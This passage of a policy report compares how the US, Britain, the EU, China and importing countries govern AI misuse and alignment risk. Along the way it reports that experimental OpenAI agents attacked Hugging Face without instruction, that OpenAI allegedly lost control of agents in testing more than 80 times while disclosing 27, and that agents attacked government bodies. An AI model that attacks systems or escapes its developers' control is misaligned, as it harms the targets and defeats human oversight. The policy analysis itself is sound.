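California took a more adversarial approach. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing on more than 80 occasions, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes his complaint that the company answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

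Bonta is relying on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also wants $2,500 for each violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted only 80 violations by each, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger because courts can count each misled customer as a separate violation, but an order to change OpenAI's practices would probably affect the company more than the fine.

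OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its technical reports and stronger safeguards. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) also reported this defence. The defence has some merit, since CBS News reported in September that Anthropic had revealed another AI hacking incident, "the fourth of its kind". But if all the labs share the problem, that is a reason for a rule that binds them all, which a lawsuit against one company can't easily achieve.

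By early December the attack had led to much political activity but no new federal statute. It is too soon to rule one out, since Singapore's laboratory law came into force more than two years after the infection that hastened it. The damage at Hugging Face was also modest, and legislators may react differently if agents shut down a hospital.

### What 684 federal documents cover

A few prominent documents may give a misleading picture of federal policy. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) scored 684 documents, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026, on their coverage of 24 risks. A document scored 1 if it never mentioned a risk and 2 if it mentioned the risk briefly without specific measures. To score 3, it had to set out measures with clear procedures, typically in at least a paragraph.

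| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 37% | 41 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Risks from AI agents interacting | 9 | 1% | 1 |

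The sample includes executive orders, agency guidance, and bills that Congress never passed, so these are not counts of national strategies. An unpassed bill counts as much as an order in force. One of the enacted texts is a section of a flood-forecasting act that set up research fellowships and listed AI as a possible topic. Nobody would expect it to discuss rogue models, so a low percentage doesn't show that officials neglected a risk they should have considered. The rows can't be added together because one document may appear in several of them.

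Comparing rows is more informative, because every row uses the same documents and scoring rules. About three times as many documents mention cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm as mention AI pursuing its own goals. Of the documents that mention the weapons and cyber risks, 43 per cent cover them in detail, compared with 26 per cent of those that mention AI pursuing its own goals. Only nine documents mention the risks of AI agents interacting, and one covers them in detail. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face six months after the sample ended.

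Under the scoring rules, a document counts only if it treats the subject as a risk. The 251 documents counted for competitive dynamics, compared with 38 for alignment, therefore shouldn't include bare calls to beat China. But it is hard to know whether the scoring was always that strict. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the scoring, after a comparison of several models with human experts on just six documents. It may have counted some documents written more out of fear of losing the race than out of fear of its effects on safety.

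Hung and colleagues warn that little coverage doesn't prove inadequate regulation. Their source database leaves out most general laws, such as the hacking statute, and may lack classified documents. The cut-off date also excludes the June 2026 order and everything that followed the July attack.

### Leadership first, and the objections

The administration argues that American safety depends on American leadership. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) describes the plan as a policy for staying ahead of China, with dominance in AI as a foundation of national security. If American companies slowed down and Chinese companies didn't, a rival beyond the reach of American law might have the best tools for cyberattack. In the June order, Trump also argued that the government needs the best technology quickly to defend itself.

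There are also practical arguments for cooperation. Companies know far more about their models than officials do, and may share more with officials who work with them than with officials who might prosecute them. A detailed law might also be out of date before it took effect. Hung and colleagues found that some enacted measures had taken more than a year to pass, and the flood-forecasting fellowships took 664 days, whereas OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5.

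Some scientists also doubt that the biological danger is close. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for gene editing, said in June 2026 that chatbots weren't yet coming up with new ideas in biology. She may be right, but someone who wants to recreate a known virus needs competent instructions more than new ideas.

Critics reply that a voluntary scheme depends on the companies it is meant to check. A developer under pressure to release a model before its competitors can skip the 30 days. Outsiders also can't judge the framework, because the White House won't publish it. Some of the pressure for firmer rules comes from the industry. Legis1 reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed that frontier developers test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency. Large companies can meet such requirements more easily than small ones, so Anthropic's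 support is partly self-interested, but it undercuts the claim that leading companies couldn't compete under them.

Rivalry with China is a stronger argument against rules on misuse than against rules on alignment. If a criminal can get the same help from a Chinese model, restricting American models achieves less. But a misaligned model first endangers the people near it, whatever rival countries are doing. In July, AI agents from a leading American company attacked a platform that American developers use, and America's lead over China protected neither company. The leading country may meet such failures first, which is a reason to have rules ready.

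### The four checks

| Check | Misuse | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Is the risk named? | Yes, in the Action Plan and the June 2026 order | In Biden's revoked order; only indirectly in the Action Plan |
| Is it assigned? | Yes: CAISI, the NSA and the White House science office | DARPA leads research; neither document makes a body responsible for checking that companies control their models |
| Is it funded? | No new money in the plan; the order depends on appropriations | No new money in the plan, though DARPA has its own budget |
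| Are the rules binding? | On attackers and on federally funded buyers of DNA, but no federal duty on AI developers to test for misuse | No federal statute; state laws and California's suit apply |

Federal policy passes the first two checks for misuse but falls short on binding rules, because no one in the federal government can make a developer test whether a model helps with weapons, or stop its release if the results are bad. The administration has set several agencies to work on cyberattacks, so "neglect" is too strong a word there. The word fits biological misuse of AI models better, since the June order covers only hacking and the DNA rules apply later, when someone tries to buy the materials.

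Alignment does worse on every check except perhaps funding. Before July 2026, officials could say that the danger was speculative and that research was a reasonable response. Since then, they have known that hundreds of AI agents attacked another company without being instructed to. Only one government has taken a developer to court over the attack, and it is a state whose AI laws the federal government has been trying to override.

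## Britain, the European Union and China: AI growth plans beside safety institutes and law

The American government tests AI models only when their developers agree, and Congress has passed no law on the most capable ones. Britain's legal position is much the same, although it has a respected testing institute and a prime minister who warns that people could lose control of AI. The European Union has a binding law that covers both misuse and alignment risk, and the EU kept those duties when it delayed others to help industry. China has binding rules for companies that offer AI to its public, but they mainly concern content, and its most explicit text on weapons and loss of control is voluntary guidance.

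### Britain's institute and the growth plan that followed

Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. In the summit's declaration, 28 countries and the EU recognised risks from deliberate misuse and from AI that doesn't follow human intentions. The institute grew out of a taskforce that had received £100 million. Its staff test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen or break into a network, and study ways to keep models under control. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) notes that the institute's first report on trends, in December 2025, drew on evaluations of more than 30 systems.

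Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Six months after winning, its government published a growth plan, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), written by Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped organise the Bletchley summit. Ministers said they would take forward all 50 of his recommendations, with slight reservations about two, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025). They accepted his proposal to expand the state's computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030, according to SCL's *UK Government issues response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025).

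*Unpacking the UK’s AI Opportunities Action Plan*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, described a shift in tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth". Another law firm, Taylor Wessing, pointed out that the government itself acknowledged the plan's lighter focus on safety. But Clifford listed British leadership on AI safety, through the institute, among the "crucial prerequisites" without which the plan's ambition would not be credible, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The growth plan therefore gave ministers a reason to keep the institute.

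The British government did much less to protect its promised AI law. A&O Shearman's *Government announces new AI Opportunities Action Plan* reported that in January 2025 the government committed to consult that spring on rules for the most powerful models and to give its AI safety institute a statutory footing. The consultation did not happen that spring, and by November 2026, more than two years after the election, Britain still had no legislation on frontier AI.

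In February 2025, a month after the growth plan, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They said it would concentrate on crime and national security, including the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and not on bias or free speech. Although the new name fits misuse better than alignment, the institute kept studying alignment, and that July it launched a £15 million international fund for alignment research. The change seems to have narrowed the institute's focus towards the most severe harms.

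### What the institute can and cannot compel

The institute can't compel a developer to do anything. It tests models because companies let it, and a company that refuses breaks no law. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the institute's work "invaluable" but pointed out that it isn't a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before its release or hear about an accident. A company can also release a model that the institute thinks is dangerous.

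The committee listed ten gaps in British law. Ministers have no statutory power to demand access to a model or to halt its deployment, and developers have no duty to report incidents or to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Controls on what companies do with models internally are also insufficient. That last gap matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were experimental models that OpenAI was still testing, so a British law that applied only at release would not yet have applied to them.

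Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, gave an example of the limits of cooperation when he questioned the prime minister on 30 November. He said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, according to the transcript he published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Anthropic may have had good reasons, such as protecting its security systems, but a regulator with a right to see the full evidence could judge those reasons for itself.

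The institute does much better on staff and expertise. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in October that it employs more than a hundred technical experts. Few governments can examine an advanced model themselves, and Britain would need people like these to enforce any future law. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similarly mixed judgement in September. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), criticised the government for concentrating on growth but credited it with "important steps" on some risks, especially to national security.

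### The prime minister's warning of November 2026

On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, about AI companies that use AI to build their next models. Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute also told Burnham there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend.

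Rules on releasing models may also be inadequate because companies use AI to build AI. Faisal reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. Much of the activity that worries the institute therefore happens inside companies, months before the public can use the resulting model.

Burnham told MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. Its four aims are that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, and that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The first aim concerns alignment, and the last partly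 concerns misuse.

Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The latest Budget adds £500 million to the £200 million from the last spending review, but the money has to cover cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as the testing of frontier models. Testing could receive only a small part of it. Cyberattacks are the more visible problem. Burnham said organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported his view that AI had helped someone attack the work and pensions ministry the week before.

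Burnham hopes the G20, a group of large economies, will agree the Compact's text at its summit in November 2027, the year Britain holds the presidency. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards before then. The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations don't bind its members. The United States is a member, and President Trump ruled out compulsory approval of new models in his June order. So independent checks, the third of Burnham's aims, could easily end up as another voluntary promise.

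Britain had a chance to join a faster effort in September, when Norway and Finland launched an initiative for international control of AI. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham* reported that more than 20 countries had joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. According to *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026), the initiative's declaration called for human control and compulsory requirements before release, and Britain had not signed it. Burnham told the United Nations that Britain could be an "honest broker" between the powers. That is a plausible reason for not signing, since a country that has already taken one group's side may find it harder to bring in Washington and Beijing. The reason would be more persuasive if Britain had rules of its own to show them.

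### Britain's reasons for waiting

Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill, for which he has given no timetable. His ministers have several arguments for this approach.

Narayan's best argument is about enforcement. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan (2026) recalled that early laws to protect child workers achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with just four inspectors. Narayan concluded that expert institutions matter as well as laws, and an AI law would achieve little if the government had no one able to test a model. But the comparison also weakens his case, because the Factory Act gave inspectors the legal right to enter a mill, while the institute's experts can test models only by invitation.

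Narayan has also argued that Britain already prevents the most dangerous AI development. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he said copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, that the country lacks the power and data centres to build "superintelligence", and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer may train a model on its own or licensed material. If it copies without permission, the owners can sue, but it probably hasn't committed a crime.

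Copyright law also doesn't stop a company from training a model abroad and selling it in Britain. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Even if a developer pays for every book it uses, its model can still help a terrorist or escape its controls. The growth plan also weakens the point about infrastructure, because ministers are trying to build the computing capacity that Narayan said was missing.

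A more serious difficulty is that American and Chinese companies make most of the best models, and the MPs accept that these firms are beyond British jurisdiction. Parliament can't inspect a laboratory in San Francisco, but it could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, as it does for foreign cars and medicines. A company might then withhold its model from Britain, a fairly small market, which is one reason to seek an international agreement.

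In its reply to the human rights committee, published on 20 November, the government relied on existing specialist regulators. They can deal with a biased hiring tool or a breach of data protection law, but none is responsible for checking whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would do more to help the victims of an AI agent than to restrain the agent's developer, and Burnham conceded that it doesn't fully deal with AI.

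In response to ministers, the business committee argues that rules would help growth. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth in British labour productivity, but argues that people and companies won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it. It also thinks Britain could sell testing services abroad. Singapore's ministers made a similar case for their laboratory law, which they presented as good for the biomedical industry.

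### The European Union's duties for powerful models

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, before the bloc's main growth plan for AI. It has special rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are models powerful enough to cause serious harm across the single market. The law presumes that a model is in this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's revoked order. The lower threshold captures more models, and the European Commission can also add models that fall below it.

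The developer of such a model has four main duties: to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; to assess and reduce systemic risks; to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office; and to protect the model against theft. The Act is binding law, and its preamble covers both misuse and alignment risk. Legislators listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that also appears in the Bletchley declaration.

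The details come from the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, because a preamble doesn't create duties by itself. Companies that sign the code agree to assess four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They set limits in advance on how much risk they will accept, and describe what they will do if a model approaches those limits. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show the AI Office that it meets its duties under the Act in some other way.

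The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were already on sale before the duties applied have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission now has powers that Britain's institute lacks. It can demand information, examine a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

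The Act has a gap like the one British MPs found, but smaller. It applies to models that companies place on the EU market and largely exempts research and testing before that point. Signatories to the code commit to assessing risks throughout a model's development, including before they sell it. But if a company builds an experimental model in California and never offers it in Europe, the AI Office may have no power over it, even if the model attacks a European company.

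### What the EU delayed when growth became the priority

In April 2025 the Commission published its growth plan, the AI Continent Action Plan. It aims to mobilise €200 billion of public and private investment, including €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. The AI Office is small by comparison. When the Commission set it up in 2024, it planned for just over 140 staff. Only some of them work on the safety of powerful models, and others promote AI research and its use in industry, which is also part of the office's mandate.

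In July 2025 the heads of dozens of large European firms called for a two-year pause in the law, including its duties for general-purpose models. The Commission refused and let those duties take effect the following month. Mistral supported the pause but also signed the code in July, which suggests that it could accept the duties even though it would have preferred to wait.

In November 2025 the Commission relented. Its simplification package, the Digital Omnibus, proposed delaying the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, grading students or assessing people for loans. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date for these uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and the date for AI built into products such as machinery from August 2027 to August 2028. The negotiators left the duties on powerful models in place.

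The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies needed to comply weren't ready. Civil rights groups saw it as a concession to industry. Both explanations are probably partly right. The high-risk rules affect thousands of European companies, whereas the duties on the most powerful models, which are meant to prevent catastrophes, fall on a handful of developers, most of them American. European businesses had less to gain from fighting those duties, which may be part of why they survived. The duties could be harder to defend if Europe succeeds in producing several frontier developers of its own.

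Opponents of the Act argue that it is one reason Europe has so few such developers. A start-up has to pay lawyers and testers before it has customers, and some foreign companies have released products late in Europe or not at all. Supporters answer that a company that can afford to train a model with 10²⁵ operations can usually afford safety tests too, and that most small firms never come near that threshold. The supporters seem to be right about the duties for systemic risk, but the opponents have a stronger case against the high-risk rules, which can apply to a small company that sells a hiring tool.

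The Commission has had the power to impose fines for only four months, so it is too early to say how firmly it will enforce the law. A case against a large American developer would need experts who understand the model and politicians willing to displease the US government.

### China's growth plans and its safety framework

China's main AI growth plan is eight years older than Britain's or the EU's. In July 2017 the State Council published the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aims to make China the world's leading centre for AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan also calls for AI to be safe and controllable, and sets a staged timetable for introducing laws, ethical standards and safety assessments. The State Council wrote these general commitments five years before ChatGPT's release, when few governments were thinking about how a chatbot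 might help someone make a weapon.

In August 2025 China followed with the "AI Plus" initiative, a plan to spread AI through science, industry, public services and daily life. The State Council wants more than 70 per cent of the relevant parts of the economy and society to use AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The plan mentions risks such as opaque models, false outputs and discrimination, but not weapons or loss of control.

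The AI Safety Governance Framework covers both dangers. Its second edition came out three weeks later, in September 2025, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The framework warns that people could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and that AI could one day escape human control. So Chinese officials, like American ones in 2012, dealt with growth and severe risk in separate documents within a month of each other. But the framework is guidance and sets no penalty for developers who ignore it.

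| Text | Date | What it includes on weapons or loss of control | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan | July 2017 | General aim of safe and controllable AI | No |
| Interim Measures for generative AI | August 2023 | Bans on terrorist and other illegal content | Yes, if they serve the public in mainland China |
| "AI Plus" initiative | August 2025 | Neither risk | No |
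| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | Both risks | No |
| Draft export controls | October 2026 | Prevention of misuse as one aim | Yes for exporters, once final |

China sets binding rules separately, in the Interim Measures of 2023, which apply to companies that offer generated text, images or other content to the public. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules. A chatbot that gave instructions for a terrorist attack would probably breach them. But the measures mainly concern political and social content, and they exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the mainland public. They would therefore not cover an experimental agent like those that attacked Hugging Face.

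Chinese regulators have since added rules for particular products. The World Internet Conference lists measures on labelling AI-generated content from March 2025, measures on AI with humanlike personalities from April 2026, and a policy on AI agents from May 2026. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, put AI safety into a national statute. It commits the state to supporting AI research and monitoring AI's risks, but places no new duty on developers to test for dangerous abilities.

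China has no single body like Britain's institute. In February 2025 several universities and research organisations formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to foreign institutes. Its members include respected researchers, but it can't order a company to do anything. As its name suggests, it combines safety and development in one organisation.

Chinese experts know about the dangers of advanced AI, so lack of awareness isn't the obstacle. The World Internet Conference's report lists contributors from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and its writing group came mainly from Chinese research institutions. The report recommends testing models for dangerous capabilities before release, keeping the means to shut them down, and approaching superhuman AI cautiously until developers can show that it is safe. It doesn't represent official policy, but it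 shows that Chinese experts can discuss these dangers publicly and in some detail.

### Who the export controls protect

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that one of the ministry's stated aims was to prevent misuse. Companies would need permission to install a restricted model on computers abroad. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explained that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

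In its current form, the draft would do little to prevent misuse. It doesn't cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or an app, and it exempts technology already made public through open-source releases. Chinese companies publish many of their best models as downloadable files. British MPs worry about such models because nobody can recall them after release and users can remove their safeguards. If the ministry's main concern were preventing weapons misuse, it would probably have started with these models. The exemptions make more sense if the ministry mainly wants to keep valuable techniques away from rivals while Chinese models continue to spread.

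Defenders of China's approach can fairly answer that open models help poorer countries and independent safety researchers, and that other governments allow them too. They can add that China has regulated AI services since 2023, while Congress and the British Parliament are still debating. Narrow rules for each product let officials respond to a new danger within months, whereas the EU took more than three years to pass its AI Act and then had to postpone parts of it. China could use the same system to regulate dangerous capabilities. Regulators would only need to add weapons knowledge and resistance to human control to the assessments they already require, and extend those assessments to models used inside companies.

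China also wants to shape international rules. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes include safe development. Burnham's Compact will have to compete with the organization for attention or work with it.

### Did safety keep its place?

| | Growth plan | Safety body or law |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | January 2025. State computing capacity to grow at least twentyfold by 2030. No legal force. | Institute founded in 2023. More than 100 technical experts and an unspecified share of £500 million. No power to compel. |
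| European Union | April 2025. Target of €200 billion in public and private investment. No legal force. | AI Act of 2024, with fines since August 2026. Just over 140 staff planned for the AI Office, including those who promote AI. |
| China | July 2017 and August 2025. A national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) since January 2025. Directs officials, not companies. | Binding rules on public services since 2023 and a voluntary framework since 2024. Several agencies share the work, so staffing is hard to compare. |

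All three governments clearly spend more on growth than on safety, but judging them by spending is a little unfair. Data centres cost much more than safety tests, so a government could spend a hundred times more on computing than on testing and still have enough testers. Better evidence comes from what happened to each safety measure when ministers turned to growth.

In Britain, the institute kept its experts, but the promised law stalled. Ministers could present the institute as an asset that attracts AI companies, while a law would have imposed duties on those companies. The EU kept its duties for the most powerful models despite direct pressure from industry, which is the strongest evidence in these cases that safety can survive a change of priorities. Those duties were easier to keep because they were already law and opponents needed a majority to remove them, whereas the British government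 could break its promise by doing nothing. China published more about severe risks as it pushed AI into more of the economy, but only as guidance.

Britain began to give AI safety more weight again in the autumn of 2026, in large part because of reports that AI agents from American laboratories had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Breese describes growing pressure on Burnham's government after these reports. So far the incidents have changed the prime minister's position more than they have changed the law.

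### The four checks

All three governments identify misuse as a risk. Britain assigns the work to its institute and the EU to its AI Office, while China divides it among the internet regulator and other agencies. Britain has announced substantial funding but hasn't separated the money for testing models from the money for cyber defence. The EU funds its office, which may not have enough specialists to deal with several large developers at once. Only the EU requires developers to look for dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons. China's content rules would probably cover a public chatbot that gave such help, but not the same company's unreleased models. Britain can use its laws on weapons, terrorism and hacking to prosecute a person who misuses a model, but it has no rule for the company that supplied the model.

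Britain, the EU and China address alignment better than the United States does. Burnham and the institute now name it explicitly, EU legislators included it in the preamble to the Act, and China's framework covers loss of control. Britain's institute has a mandate and funding to study alignment. The EU is again the only one of the three to impose a binding duty on developers, and its AI Office must judge whether they are managing the problem. Responsibility is least clear in China, where the researchers best placed to examine the problem have no authority over companies.

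The EU therefore passes for both risks on paper, with reservations about staffing and about models that never reach its market. China passes only partly on misuse and fails on alignment because it has no binding rule. Britain fails the last check for both risks. Its government pays more than a hundred experts to study the danger, so "neglect" is a poor description of the government overall, but it better fits the handling of the AI bill. Ministers promised binding rules in 2024, and their own institute has now told them that nobody knows how to make a model reliably do what its developers intend, but developers in Britain can still refuse to let the institute examine their models.

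## AI strategies in countries that mostly import the technology

Most governments can't regulate frontier AI developers because none operate in their country. They buy access to American models or download Chinese ones, and they publish AI strategies mainly to promote the technology's use in farms, clinics and public offices. Researchers who compare these strategies find a lot about growth and ethics but little about weapons or loss of control, although few of the researchers looked for those last two subjects. Some of this omission is reasonable, since a safety rule in Zambia won't change what happens in a Californian laboratory. Governments have less excuse for ignoring cheap precautions they could take at home.

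### What the large surveys counted

In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) found that 95 of the 205 countries and territories they searched had published a national AI strategy by the end of 2025. They coded 74 strategy documents, marking each theme as present or absent. Support for AI research appeared in 71 documents and ethical use of AI in 68. Only 23 documents included human rights among their goals, and 15 included national security.

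The survey is good evidence of what governments want from AI, but its figure of 15 can't show whether they ignore catastrophic risk. Faveri and Bhasin point out that a country may deal with security in a separate strategy. Their list of themes also has no entry for weapons or loss of control. The nearest entries are general ones such as "Safe and Responsible AI", which a single sentence could satisfy, so a strategy with a chapter on engineered pathogens could get the same score as one that never mentions them.

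Faveri and Bhasin report leaving 11 non-English strategies out of their sample, but their appendix marks 20 countries' strategies as non-English. Six of those countries are in Latin America, so the results may not represent that region well.

Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023), in *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, also recorded which topics each of 34 strategies covered. They concluded that China, India and Japan concentrated on AI's promise and the United States more on its dangers. But Russia scored high on ethics, bias, transparency and trust, while Canada scored low on all four, which surprised the researchers. Their description of the United States also predates Trump's return to office.

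More recently, Radu (2026), in *Charting the AI Landscape*, compared 25 countries and found that a "pro-innovation paradigm" still dominates. Catastrophic risk wasn't one of that comparison's eight headings either. The study of 684 American documents scored weapons and misaligned AI as separate risks. A similar study of importing states would be far more informative than these surveys.

### A search for biosecurity

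NTI's *Risky Business* reports that 27 per cent of 141 countries in the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) had national AI strategies, and that none of these strategies addressed biosecurity. That is about 38 strategies. The count probably dates from 2024, because NTI's undated summary refers to the Paris AI summit of February 2025 as upcoming.

The result is more useful than a count of ethical themes, but it is becoming outdated. Faveri and Bhasin's sample includes strategies that Nigeria and Zambia published in 2024 and that Egypt and Kenya published in 2025. NTI's search may have been too early to include some or all of them. Nigeria's strategy has a formal framework for assessing risks, so a new search might no longer find zero.

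NTI also found that richer countries had taken only first steps. When their AI strategies mentioned biosecurity at all, they mostly discussed reporting requirements and plans to assess the risk. The gap between rich and poor countries' strategies was therefore smaller than the zero suggests. But other laws are unlikely to make up for the omission in most of Africa, where governments do very little to oversee dual-use research.

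### African strategies and speeches

The most detailed study of importing states' AI policies covers Africa. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements by ten African governments and the African Union from 2023 to 2026, along with AI strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the Union. They read every document in full and rated it by hand because the collection was too small and varied for statistical text analysis.

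They rated the emphasis on development "high" in all 14 strategies. The safety ratings varied much more.

| Government | Safety in the strategy | Safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
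| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |
| Benin, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal | Low | Not rated |
| Uganda | Not rated | Low |

Four governments scored lower on their leaders' speeches than on their officials' written strategies, and only South Africa scored higher on speeches. The gap is widest in Ethiopia, whose prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI". Speeches may be a better guide to a government's priorities, because strategies often contain promises that the government lacks the means to keep.

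Iluobe and Selvan counted ethics and governance as part of safety, so a government can get a high safety rating without having thought about catastrophe. Governments focused mostly on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Kenya's officials, for example, wrote about lost jobs, the power of large platforms and "data colonialism", meaning foreign control of a country's data.

Iluobe and Selvan call the nearer harms "proximate" and the longer-term dangers "structural". Structural dangers include a few companies or states gaining too much power, people losing oversight of AI, and advanced systems pursuing goals that conflict with human welfare. They found very little about these dangers. But their categories have no clear place for a terrorist who uses AI to make a pathogen, so the study is better evidence on alignment than on catastrophic misuse.

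The individual ratings are less reliable than the general pattern. Iluobe and Selvan don't report checking whether another reader would reach the same ratings. They rated each government on about three speeches or statements, so one unusual speech could change a score. They also conclude that existing African policies seem to give structural risks "no attention at all", which is probably too strong, since they write that Morocco has gone further than any other African country in stressing the risks of advanced AI.

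Their explanation for the pattern is convincing. Near-term harms have identifiable victims, some of them politicians, and fit the work of existing regulators. During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and automated accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions. OpenAI later reported attempts to use its tools to influence Ghana's presidential election. As with biotechnology, governments pay most attention to the kind of harm they have already seen.

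### India's mission and guidelines

India relies heavily on foreign models but is trying to build its own. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion at the time). By August 2025 the mission was offering start-ups and researchers more than 38,000 advanced chips at subsidised rates and supporting four start-ups building large models. It also set up an AI Safety Institute, which tests systems and drafts standards.

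India briefly had a stricter policy than the United States has now. In early March 2024, the government told companies to get its permission before releasing under-tested models. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), the government dropped that demand in a new advisory on 15 March and asked for warnings on unreliable outputs instead. The new advisory mostly covered unlawful content, discrimination and elections.

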